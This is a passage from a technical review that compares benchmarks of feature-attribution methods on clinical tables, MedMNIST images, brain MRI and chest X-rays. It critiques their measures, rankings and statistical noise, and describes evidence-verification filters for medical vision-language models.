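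Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they use different reference inputs. Their simulations favor this conclusion because they contained no interactions or correlated columns, the other main reasons methods disagree. For any additive model, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley sampling give identical attributions if they share a reference, and correlation ignores the constant shift that a different reference causes.

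### Networks built by hand

If the trouble is that a trained network differs from the formula, one solution is not to train it. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network shows one known behaviour. They point out that an answer derived from the data has no guaranteed connection to an imperfect model trained on them. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison. The table shows the mean squared error of each attribution for the hand-built network, then for the trained one:

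| Behaviour | Gradient times Input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.001 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.055 / 0.068 |
| A category changes another feature's weight | 0.000 / 0.124 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.073 / 0.074 |
| A value of zero carries information | 11.899 / 0.953 | 0.000 / 0.345 | 0.000 / 0.218 |
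| Logical AND | 0.094 / 0.066 | 0.000 / 0.044 | 0.010 / 0.045 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 / 0.066 | 0.000 / 0.034 | 0.010 / 0.034 |

This comparison includes actual Shapley sampling, which was close to Integrated Gradients in most of the six tests on the trained networks. Gradient times Input had the largest error of the three methods in all six.

The hand-built networks produce much larger differences, but these depend on how the networks were wired. Lee and colleagues suggest that gradients fail on the hand-built cancelling network because cancellation sets them to zero, while a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many units. Integrated Gradients depends on a network's score and not on its weights, so its lower error on the trained network means that the two networks' scores differ somewhere on the line from the reference to the input, perhaps at fractional values that a category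 never takes in the data.

Even when a network is fully known, the correct attributions depend on how credit for an interaction is divided. Suppose a feature has a weight of 1 when a category is 0 and 3 when the category is 1. If the feature is 2 and the category is 1, the score is 6. With zeros as the reference, exact Shapley values give 4 to the feature and 2 to the category. The benchmark's correct answer is probably 6 and 0, since Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients have no error there and Shapley sampling does. Both answers add up to 6, so part of Shapley sampling's 0.073 error likely comes from dividing the interaction differently, not from a mistake. Using too few orderings would also add some error.

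Another of the tests contradicts Katakam's answers. It includes features that add the same amount to every class's logit and so can't affect the class probabilities. Lee and colleagues expect these features to get zero attribution, but Katakam's constructed answer would give them a nonzero attribution. The right answer depends on whether the attribution explains the probability or the logit. The test also showed that the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular software library, applied a correction to probabilities that the original paper recommends for logits. DeepLIFT's error was 62.9 with the default settings and zero once Lee and colleagues applied the correction to the logits.

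### Suppressor variables

Some benchmarks define the right answer by which features are related to the disease, instead of which features the model uses. The choice of definition matters most for suppressors, which are unrelated to the disease but help the model correct other features. An example is the offset of the machine that took a blood reading. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the label.

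Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what this implies for a model with two features:

x1 = z + η1, x2 = η2

Here z is 1 for patients with the disease and −1 for the others, and η1 and η2 are correlated noise. Feature 2 alone predicts the disease no better than chance. In one setting, the noise has variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, and the best classifier uses the score x1 − 1.01·x2. Feature 1 alone would give 87% accuracy, but subtracting the part of its noise that feature 2 predicts raises that to 97%.

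The gradient gives feature 2, the suppressor, about the same importance as feature 1. In other settings the suppressor's weight can be more than twice feature 1's, although weights depend on the features' units. The suppressor's contribution in this example is smaller, typically about half the size of feature 1's.

Shapley values with conditional removal have the same problem, even though they account for the correlation. If feature 2 is added first, it gets no credit, because on its own it contains no information about the disease. If it is added after feature 1, it gets credit for correcting the reading. Its average credit is therefore generally not zero.

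The activation pattern, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, does give the suppressor zero. It uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. The model has subtracted the part of the output that varied with feature 2, so feature 2's covariance with the output is zero. This is the right answer for a researcher looking for signs of the disease, but it would mislead an engineer, because accuracy would drop from 97% to 87% if the hospital stopped recording feature 2 and filled in its average.

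Wilming and colleagues also show that removing features, as a deletion test does, makes the suppressor look important. They consider this a flaw in such tests, but the model does use the suppressor, so a test of faithfulness should detect it. Their criticism does apply when people read the result as a fact about the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* notes, for example, that advice on how to change a prediction may include changing a suppressor, which would do nothing for the patient.

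A recent comparison on cancer data depends on the same choice. Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, trained networks to predict survival from the activity of 2,000 genes, using 6,248 samples from 15 types of cancer. They then counted how many of each method's top 100 genes were associated with survival when tested one at a time. DeepSHAP had the highest median count, 37.5. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network's layers, had a count about a third lower, but its genes had the most support in databases of known cancer genes. Testing genes one at a time treats suppressors, and genes that matter only in combination with others, as errors.

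The same study shows that methods that change one column at a time can underestimate the importance of correlated columns. Permutation importance shuffles one gene's values among the patients and measures the loss of accuracy. If other genes carry the same information, the loss is close to zero, as it is for the redundant features 1 and 2 of the four-feature classifier. The top 100 genes from permutation importance overlapped between training runs barely more than expected by chance. Occluding single genes should have the same weakness.

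### Tree ensembles and clinical records

All of these benchmarks used neural networks, but hospitals often use tree ensembles for tabular data, such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. *Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) cites comparisons in which tree ensembles match or beat neural networks on small and medium-sized tables, partly because they handle mixed column types and filled-in missing values well. Trees have no useful gradients, which leaves occlusion and Shapley values for explaining them.

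Sarpong and Commey give the running time of TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values, as proportional to the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, the product is 230,400, regardless of how many columns the table has. TreeSHAP has two modes, and *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) notes that the standard software uses the conditional one unless the user supplies background data. Two studies that report TreeSHAP may therefore have computed different quantities.

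Qureshi and colleagues compared TreeSHAP with LIME using a random forest on four public healthcare tables. TreeSHAP reconstructed the model's score exactly, while LIME gave simpler explanations that matched the model less well and varied more between patients. TreeSHAP guarantees exact reconstruction on any table, a property called completeness. Dividing the score equally among all the columns would also reconstruct it exactly, without showing which columns influenced the model.

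A larger clinical comparison reversed Katakam's order of SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of network on hospital records that follow patients over time. The networks predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They scored each attribution method by multiplying comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency, so higher is better. Integrated Gradients beat SHAP in seven of the nine combinations of network and task, and beat a random ranking in all nine. For networks with attention, an attention-based method beat Integrated Gradients in four of six combinations.

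For SHAP, Fan and colleagues used KernelSHAP instead of the DeepSHAP in Katakam's benchmark. They compared the methods with the trained networks instead of a formula, so their test is closer to a test of faithfulness. The test is weakest for ketoacidosis, which makes up a third of the comparison, because the networks hardly recognised the condition. They were over 99% accurate because ketoacidosis is rare, but their F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, were between 0.06 and 0.17 out of 1.

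Computing time may determine which method to use before faithfulness does. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take about 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and the attention-based method was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients.

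## Ten medical image datasets and three model architectures

The relative ranking of SHAP and Integrated Gradients changed from one tabular benchmark to another. On medical images, the ranking of methods also depends on the type of network and scan. The most direct evidence comes from *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 paper by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues at a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR, which compared 11 attribution methods on three networks and 11 datasets.

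Ten of the datasets come from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images for testing classifiers. They cover CT scans, eye images, microscopy, skin photographs and breast ultrasound. The eleventh is a sample of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Kowsar and colleagues left out MedMNIST's two chest X-ray datasets, mainly because of severe class imbalance. In five of the ten medical datasets, the network identifies an organ (the three CT sets) or a type of cell (the blood and kidney sets) rather than a disease.

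ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-Base is a transformer. CLIP also uses a transformer, but its developers trained it to match images with captions rather than to sort images into classes. The study computes feature attributions only for images that the network classified correctly.

Of the five standard methods, the study includes sensitivity analysis (with the derivative's sign kept), Integrated Gradients and occlusion, but not Gradient times Input or Shapley sampling. Its other eight methods are Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and five variants of Integrated Gradients.

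### Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad

Grad-CAM explains the score through the network's last convolutional layer instead of through the pixels. That layer produces many small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to a different pattern. Grad-CAM weights the maps by their gradients, adds them up and discards negative values:

weight of map k = average of ∂s/∂Aᵏ over all positions in the map

attribution at a position = max(0, Σk weight of map k · Aᵏ at that position)

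Suppose one map has a value of 4 in its top left cell and a weight of 0.5, and another has a value of 2 in its bottom right cell and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −2 in the bottom right, and Grad-CAM keeps only the positive value. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. ResNet-50 produces a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A transformer has no final convolutional layer, so users arrange the outputs for its image patches into a grid instead.

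SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

attribution of feature i = (1/n) · Σj ∂s/∂xi (x + noise j)

Kowsar and colleagues used 25 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. In the four-feature classifier, lowering features 1 and 2 from 0.51 to 0.49 makes their derivatives jump from 0 to 1. With this noise, the expected average derivative moves only from 0.46 to 0.54.

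### Information curves and instability

The study's six measures include the insertion test, the deletion test and infidelity, which compares attributions with changes in the score. Two others, PIC and AIC, start from a blurred image and restore its regions in order of attribution. PIC tracks the network's confidence as a share of its confidence in the original image, and AIC tracks whether the network classifies the restored image correctly. Both plot this against the image's entropy, a measure of how much information it contains, whereas the insertion test uses the number of restored pixels. The final value for both PIC and AIC is the area under the curve, and higher is better.

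PIC and AIC are closer to two more insertion tests than to measures of localisation, which is what Kowsar and colleagues call them. Neither compares the heatmap with a known location, such as an expert's outline of a tumour.

The sixth measure is instability, the largest change in the attribution when the input changes slightly:

instability = max over small changes e of ‖attribution(x + e) − attribution(x)‖

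Lower is better, but low instability doesn't show that an attribution is faithful. A map that highlighted the same corner of every image would have an instability of zero. In the example above, the derivative changes between 0.51 and 0.49, so a faithful attribution has to jump too. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, add that existing measures don't check whether the prediction stayed the same. An unstable attribution may therefore reflect an unstable model.

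### How the ranks change

For every dataset and network, Kowsar and colleagues ranked the 11 methods on each of the six measures and averaged each method's ranks. The table shows the overall rank of five methods, with the average rank over all 11 datasets in brackets.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 2 (4.92) | 7 (5.85) | 6 (5.53) |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 (5.84) | 9 (6.61) | 5 (5.42) |
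| Occlusion | 3 (5.18) | 5 (5.35) | 1 (4.41) |
| Grad-CAM | 4 (5.39) | 1 (3.49) | 2 (4.77) |
| SmoothGrad | 1 (4.58) | 11 (6.94) | 7 (6.00) |

The published ranks for ViT-Base and CLIP each skip two numbers and go up to 12, although there are only 11 methods. If the ranks had no gaps, occlusion would be third on ViT-Base and Integrated Gradients would be third on CLIP.

The averages are closer together than the ranks suggest. If the measures ranked the methods at random, a method's average over 11 datasets would be 6, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. This treats PIC and AIC as one measure, for a reason given below, and the others as independent. Grad-CAM's 3.49 on ViT-Base is more than five standard deviations below 6. Integrated Gradients' 5.84 on ResNet-50 is within half a standard deviation of 6, so its eighth place there means little.

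The best method also changes with the type of image. The last column shows the average rank that the best of 11 methods would reach by chance:

| Images (number of datasets) | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP | Best by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs (1) | Grad-CAM, 2.67 | Grad-CAM, 2.17 | SmoothGrad, 2.83 | 3.5 |
| CT (3) | Sensitivity analysis and Blur IG, 4.83 | Grad-CAM, 4.00 | Grad-CAM, 4.22 | 4.6 |
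| Eye (2) | SmoothGrad, 2.33 | Grad-CAM, 2.67 | Integrated Gradients, 4.08 | 4.2 |
| Microscopy (3) | Sensitivity analysis and SmoothGrad, 4.17 | Grad-CAM, 3.06 | Occlusion, 4.44 | 4.6 |
| Skin (1) | Guided Backprop, 4.17 | Guided Backprop, 3.83 | Occlusion, 2.83 | 3.5 |
| Ultrasound (1) | Sensitivity analysis, 3.83 | IG with SmoothGrad, 3.67 | Occlusion, 4.00 | 3.5 |

None of the three winning methods on ultrasound did better than the best of 11 random rankings would, and the ultrasound test set has only 156 images. Kowsar and colleagues use these results to write a guide that recommends a method for each network and type of scan. Their recommendation of Grad-CAM for ViT-Base has some support, but most of their advice for individual types of scan does not.

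Some of these winners also conflict with the detailed results in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. Photographs, skin and ultrasound have one dataset each, so their average ranks in the main text should match those in the supplement, but the winner differs in five of the nine combinations of image type and architecture. For ultrasound with ResNet-50, for instance, occlusion and sensitivity analysis have average ranks of 3.83 and 5.50 in the supplement, but 4.83 and 3.83 in the main text.

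### Measures that repeat each other or add noise

PIC and AIC measure different things, but the supplement lists identical values for them in all 363 rows, including the standard deviations. One column is probably a copy of the other. Because the values are identical, every average rank counts the same measurement twice. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, counting it once moves occlusion from joint fifth to eighth, behind Integrated Gradients.

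On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scores 0.500 on all ten medical datasets, with almost no variation between images. This is the area under a straight line from 0 to 1, so the curves may have had no usable points between their two ends. On the skin images, 0.500 still ties for first place because most other methods scored slightly less.

Infidelity has a different problem, which is that random sampling can change how the methods rank. Guided Backprop differs from the plain gradient only in how it treats units that set negative values to zero. The transformers for the ImageNet photographs use a smoother unit instead, so the two methods should produce the same map. On ViT-Base, their insertion, deletion and PIC scores are identical, but their infidelity scores are 0.096 and 0.098. That difference must come from random sampling. All 11 methods score between 0.090 and 0.101, so an error of 0.002 in either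 direction could move the plain gradient anywhere from third to eighth.

The noise is worse for CLIP on the ultrasound images. Guided Backprop ranks first on infidelity and the plain gradient ranks eighth, even though their insertion, deletion and PIC scores again match exactly. The overall CLIP ranking lists the same attribution twice, sixth under one name and eighth under the other.

Kowsar and colleagues also rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 before computing the measures. Attributions of −2, 0 and 2 become 0, 0.5 and 1, so a pixel with no effect appears to raise the score. Insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the pixels, which rescaling preserves, but infidelity depends on the signs and sizes of the attributions. They conclude that faithfulness and stability vary independently, partly because infidelity barely differs between methods while instability differs a lot, but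 the same pattern would appear if infidelity mostly measured noise.

### Two opposite results for instability

Nishankar and colleagues also measured instability for ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. The two studies have five methods in common:

| Method | Kowsar and colleagues | Nishankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.000 | 0.938 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.350 | 0.887 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.477 | 0.770 |
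| Grad-CAM | 0.575 | 0.273 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.242 |

The scales may differ, but the two rankings are exact opposites. The result from Nishankar and colleagues is easier to believe because averaging over noise should make a gradient steadier, and SmoothGrad was steadier than the plain gradient on all eight of their networks.

Kowsar and colleagues attribute occlusion's instability of zero to its "deterministic sliding window", but a fault in the calculation seems more likely. The plain gradient is deterministic too, and occlusion has an instability of 0.467 on ViT-Base with the same window. A zero also means that the map didn't change at all for any of the photographs, although occlusion is built from scores that change with the input. The zeros matter for the ranking because occlusion has one on eight of the 11 datasets with ResNet-50, which puts it first or joint first on instability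 each time.

### The networks and the size of the images

The ResNet-50 networks for the kidney-cell and retina-photograph datasets put almost every test image in a single class. Kowsar and colleagues note that PIC and AIC fail in such cases, but they still compute average ranks for both datasets. They had required an AUC of at least 0.80, but AUC measures how well the scores order the images, so a network can meet that threshold and still put every image in the same class. Since they explain only correct predictions, nearly all the explained images in these two datasets share one label.

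Standard MedMNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels. Kowsar and colleagues enlarged smaller images to 224 by 224, which spreads each original pixel over a block of about 8 by 8. A heatmap with 50,176 positions therefore describes only 784 original pixels. Their 10 by 10 occlusion window hides little more than one original pixel. When a deletion test removes a single enlarged pixel, its neighbours still reveal its value. On a full-size scan, the same window would hide a real detail, so occlusion could do better or worse there.

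"ViT-Base" also refers to two different networks. The supplement lists a standard transformer for the photographs and MedViT, which combines convolutions with attention, for the medical images. The scores fit this description because Guided Backprop and the plain gradient match on the photographs but not on the medical images. Any difference between photographs and medical images on "ViT-Base" may therefore come from the change of network.

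### The proposed explanations

Kowsar and colleagues offer a reason for each change in which method performs best, but ran no experiment to isolate any of these reasons. They suggest that Grad-CAM does well on ViT-Base because attention gives each patch information from the whole image. ResNet-50's last layer describes local patterns, which may be more useful for some types of scan than others. The data neither support nor contradict this explanation.

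Their tables show that on ViT-Base, SmoothGrad was more stable than the plain gradient on eight of the ten medical datasets. This contradicts their further suggestion that SmoothGrad does badly on ViT-Base because averaging over noise destabilises the gradients of attention layers, so something else must have lowered its rank.

The proposed explanation for CLIP is that its training makes gradients reflect the match between images and captions rather than the boundaries between classes, which would favor occlusion because it doesn't use gradients. However, Grad-CAM, which does use gradients, came second on CLIP, and Integrated Gradients, which also uses them, had its best rank there. Kowsar and colleagues also treat CLIP and ViT-Base as the same network with different training, because both supposedly divide the image into 32-by-32-pixel patches. But according to the supplement, the ViT-Base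 for photographs uses 16-by-16-pixel patches, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of the network's design.

### LATEC, an earlier and larger benchmark

Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, introduced the LATEC benchmark in 2024. It covers 17 methods and 20 measures on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three networks for each type of data. The images include retinal scans, and the volumes come from MedMNIST's 3D sets of adrenal glands, organs and blood vessels. Each score rests on only 50 inputs per dataset. The table shows average ranks among the 17 methods, where lower is better:

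| Method | Faithfulness, images | Faithfulness, volumes | Stability, images | Stability, volumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 10.7 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Gradient times Input | 7.1 | 5.8 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| Occlusion | 9.3 | 10.6 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 12.8 | 6.5 | 9.8 |

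Expected Gradients did well throughout, and Klein and colleagues recommend it as a first choice. Gradient times Input scored slightly higher than Integrated Gradients on faithfulness, which is surprising given its failures on small formulas.

We can learn almost nothing about Shapley values from KernelSHAP's poor result. Klein and colleagues divided each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 196 patches for a 224 by 224 image, but gave KernelSHAP only ten samples to estimate the patches' attributions. Shapley sampling would need 197 model runs for a single ordering of the patches.

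On the volumes, three of LATEC's 11 faithfulness measures rank all 17 methods in exactly the same order, although they calculate different things, so the average ranks count that order three times. With all 11 measures, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP are nearly tied, with average ranks of 8.6 and 8.8. Without the three matching measures, Integrated Gradients is clearly ahead, with 7.4 against 10.6.

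Occlusion averaged 9.3 on images, but it ranked third when the test removed patches and 15th in the deletion test, which removes smaller groups of pixels. Klein and colleagues explain that removing patches nearly repeats occlusion's own calculation. Their use of many measures makes this kind of advantage visible, but a method's average still depends on how many of the measures resemble it.

The two benchmarks disagree about how much rankings depend on architecture. Kowsar and colleagues find that rankings change strongly between networks, while Klein and colleagues find that they mostly stay the same, with Grad-CAM and its relatives among the exceptions. Part of the disagreement may come from noise, which changes a ranking more when it rests on six measures than on 20. A result from Nishankar and colleagues falls in between. They ranked methods by whether the brightest pixel fell inside a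 box around the object, which is a test of plausibility. The average correlation between the rankings on eight networks was 0.35. Earlier medical studies of transformers were no more consistent, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which suggests that results may depend on the disease, the type of image and the test.

Grad-CAM's performance depended on the network in each study, but the type of network that suited it differed. In LATEC, it ranked third for faithfulness on convolutional image networks and between ninth and tenth on the transformer. In the study by Kowsar and colleagues, it ranked fourth on ResNet-50 and first on ViT-Base. This may be because Grad-CAM needs adapting for transformers, and researchers do this differently. Klein and colleagues, for example, take the absolute values of the layer's outputs because the map would otherwise sometimes be empty.

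## Chest X-rays: expert annotations and the evidence a model uses

Kowsar and colleagues left chest X-rays out of their benchmark, but many other comparisons of medical heatmaps use them because radiologists have marked the signs of disease on thousands of these images. Early studies scored a heatmap by how well it matched the radiologists' marks. Some recent studies first test whether the model's answer depends on the marked region at all.

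### Scoring heatmaps against outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight attribution methods on networks that detect pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung) or pneumonia. They treated each pixel's attribution as a guess at whether the pixel lay inside the radiologists' outline or box. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the mark, and recall is the share of the mark that the heatmap covers. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

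| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the experts' marks on other images | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI, the best method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI sums Integrated Gradients attributions within each segment of the image. The average of the experts' marks is the same for every patient and uses no classifier, yet it outperformed Integrated Gradients on both datasets and, on pneumonia, every method except XRAI.

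Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend training a network to locate the disease if a hospital wants its location. Their comparison is weaker as a test of faithfulness, because a heatmap can score well by highlighting where the disease usually appears. XRAI failed their version of the randomisation check. Its heatmaps for a network with random weights were more similar to the original heatmaps than two different patients' heatmaps were to each other.

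Radiologists also disagree with one another, so a perfect match is an unfair standard. A 2022 study by Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore included a human benchmark. As Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*, two radiologists outlined ten conditions on chest X-rays, and three others outlined the same conditions independently. Grad-CAM matched the first pair's outlines better than six other methods, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, but its average overlap was 24% below the three radiologists'. The gap was widest for small findings and complicated shapes, which may be partly because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse.

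Researchers still score models this way. *XBench* (2025) tests seven image-text matching models on 12,601 cases and reports that they do worst on small, overlapping and diffuse findings.

### Brain scans with a known answer

A brain MRI usually consists of several types of image, each of which brings out different features of the tissue. Jin, Li and Hamarneh, in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, compared 16 methods in 2022 on networks that separate low-grade from high-grade brain tumours using four types of image. Their score rewards a heatmap for falling on the tumour in the types of image that matter most:

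score = Σm wm · (share of the attribution in image m that falls on the tumour) / Σm wm

The weight wm is the Shapley value of image type m, computed from how much the network's accuracy drops when the values in the tumour region of that type of image are set to zero. On scans of real patients, the score still depends on an expert's outline of the tumour.

They also made artificial scans for which they knew what the network used. The tumour's shape always matched the label in one type of image, called T1C, and matched it 70% of the time in another, called FLAIR. When the two contradicted each other in test scans, the network followed T1C at least 99% of the time. A faithful heatmap should therefore highlight the tumour in T1C. The results for the five standard methods were:

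| Method | Real scans | Artificial scans | Removal test | Time per heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 2 s |
| Gradient times Input | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 2 s |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1 min |
| Occlusion | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 16 min |
| Shapley sampling | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 34 min |

The removal test deletes features in order of attribution and compares the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from random deletion, so a higher score is better. Of the five methods, Shapley sampling scored best on this test and worst on the artificial scans. Guided Backprop had the highest score of the 16 methods on the artificial scans, at 0.49, although it had failed the randomisation check by Adebayo and colleagues.

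Even here, the tumour outline is an imperfect reference for scoring attribution maps. One kind of artificial tumour was round and the other irregular, so the healthy tissue just outside the edge also carries evidence about which kind it is. A faithful map could highlight that tissue and score lower as a result.

Six neurosurgeons also rated how closely heatmaps of real scans matched their own judgement. Agreement among their ratings was 0.16, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. Jin and colleagues observed that doctors tended to assume the heatmap showed exactly what the model had used, and accepted or rejected the prediction accordingly. This is risky because the heatmap scores for correct and incorrect predictions largely overlapped.

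### When the model is at fault

A heatmap that misses the disease may still be accurate, because the model may use other evidence. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, gradient maps for correct diagnoses highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and writing on the image. These maps alone can't establish whether the network relied on the wires, because we don't know whether the maps are accurate.

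The problem is worse for vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. They can often answer from the question alone. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports that LLaVA-RAD, a model for chest X-rays, gave the same answer in 99.1% of cases when it received only the text.

The strongest current models also report diseases that aren't there. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used software to erase lesions from X-rays, colonoscopy photographs and other medical images. Nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, still reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions. Some of the erasures were incomplete, and two trainee physicians still saw a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. But the physicians' readings supported the erasures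 in colonoscopy, and the leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. If a model would report a polyp whether or not the image contained one, a heatmap that highlights the polyp is misleading, even if it matches the doctor's outline.

### Keeping only verified evidence

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, try to separate the model's faults from the method's. They started with 6,170 questions about findings that experts had marked on chest X-rays, such as "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly in the image?" The correct answer is always yes. They kept a question for a given model only if it passed three filters:

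1. The model answers yes.
2. The answer changes to no when RadEdit, an image-editing model for chest X-rays, removes the finding from the marked region.
3. The answer stays yes when RadEdit edits everything outside the marked region, once with the instruction to remove the same finding and once to remove any abnormality.

If the answer changes under the edit in step 2 but not under those in step 3, the marked region was necessary for the answer, and a faithful attribution should highlight at least part of it. The resulting benchmark, MedGround-Bench, has 3,940 samples. In 1,880 of them the model answers directly, and in 2,060 it reasons step by step first. A question counts as a separate sample for each combination of model and mode in which it passes.

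The six models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They are much smaller than the leading models, but their weights are public, which methods based on gradients or attention require.

Only about a tenth of the correct direct answers passed both editing steps. Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions from one dataset correctly, but only 3% of the questions passed all the filters. A model that always said yes would answer every question correctly but never pass step 2. An older benchmark that compared heatmaps with outlines for all correct answers would have counted many such cases as failures of the attribution methods.

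Xiong and colleagues then compared 11 existing methods with their own, MedFocus. They kept the highest 10% of each map's values, drew boxes around the connected patches and compared these boxes with the verified region. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the two share divided by the area that either covers. The table shows the IoU for direct answers, as a percentage, on each of the three source datasets:

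| Method | ImaGenome | PadChest-GR | VinDR-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.24 | 22.73 | 7.73 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.47 | 20.33 | 8.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.71 | 13.06 | 9.38 |
| Occlusion | 22.16 | 20.56 | 13.62 |
| MedFocus | 54.28 | 33.02 | 14.86 |

The best existing method on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR is gradient-weighted attention, which multiplies a transformer's attention weights by their gradients. It covered at least 99.9% of the verified region on every dataset, and its precision was almost equal to its IoU. Boxes that covered nearly the whole image would produce both results. Its IoU would then be the average share of the image that the verified region occupies, which is about 39% on ImaGenome, 23% on PadChest-GR and 8% on VinDR-CXR.

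### How the threshold reverses the order

A map that keeps only 10% of the pixels can't cover a region that fills 39% of the image. Even if every one of those pixels were in the right place, the IoU would be about 26%, although drawing boxes around them can raise it somewhat. Xiong and colleagues therefore also chose the best threshold for each method and model, using 144 separate questions. The table shows IoU over all three datasets:

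| Method | Fixed threshold | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from a single head | 14.01 | 25.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.24 | 26.40 |
| Occlusion | 20.41 | 25.84 |
| MedFocus (no threshold) | 37.93 | 37.93 |

Occlusion is well ahead of Integrated Gradients at the fixed threshold and slightly behind after tuning. The 0.56-point gap after tuning means little, because recomputing the maps changed Integrated Gradients' fixed-threshold score by 1.64 points, from 11.6 in the earlier results for the three datasets combined to 13.24 here.

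Averaged over the same samples, gradient-weighted attention scores 26.3, so the tuned versions of Integrated Gradients and occlusion are no better than a box around the entire X-ray. They do contain some information about location. Their precision was 34.5% for Integrated Gradients and 37.6% for occlusion, whereas pixels chosen at random would fall inside the verified region about 26% of the time. Part of that advantage may come from highlighting the chest rather than the corners of the image. The average of experts' marks, which Arun and colleagues used, would have been a good control.

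IoU also penalises a map for leaving out parts of the annotated region, even though the filters don't check that the model uses all of it. Suppose a model recognises an enlarged heart from its left edge. Editing the whole heart changes the model's answer, so the sample passes the filters, but a faithful map would highlight only the edge and get a low IoU. Xiong and colleagues conclude that existing methods often fail to identify the evidence the models used, but their results show more directly that the methods fail to recover the whole annotated region.

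### Occlusion by anatomical region

MedFocus is itself a form of occlusion, with parts of the body in place of square patches. It locates 11 anatomical regions, such as each lung and the outline of the heart, by matching the X-ray to a healthy one with known regions. It then blacks out a box around each region, and around four pairs such as both lungs, and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

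effect of region c = Σt max(0, log p(word t | original image) − log p(word t | image without c))

The sum runs over the answer's tokens, which can be words or parts of words. If blacking out the left lung lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.3, the effect is log 3, or about 1.1. MedFocus uses the region or pair with the largest effect as the attribution. If no region lowers the probability by more than a quarter, it marks the whole image.

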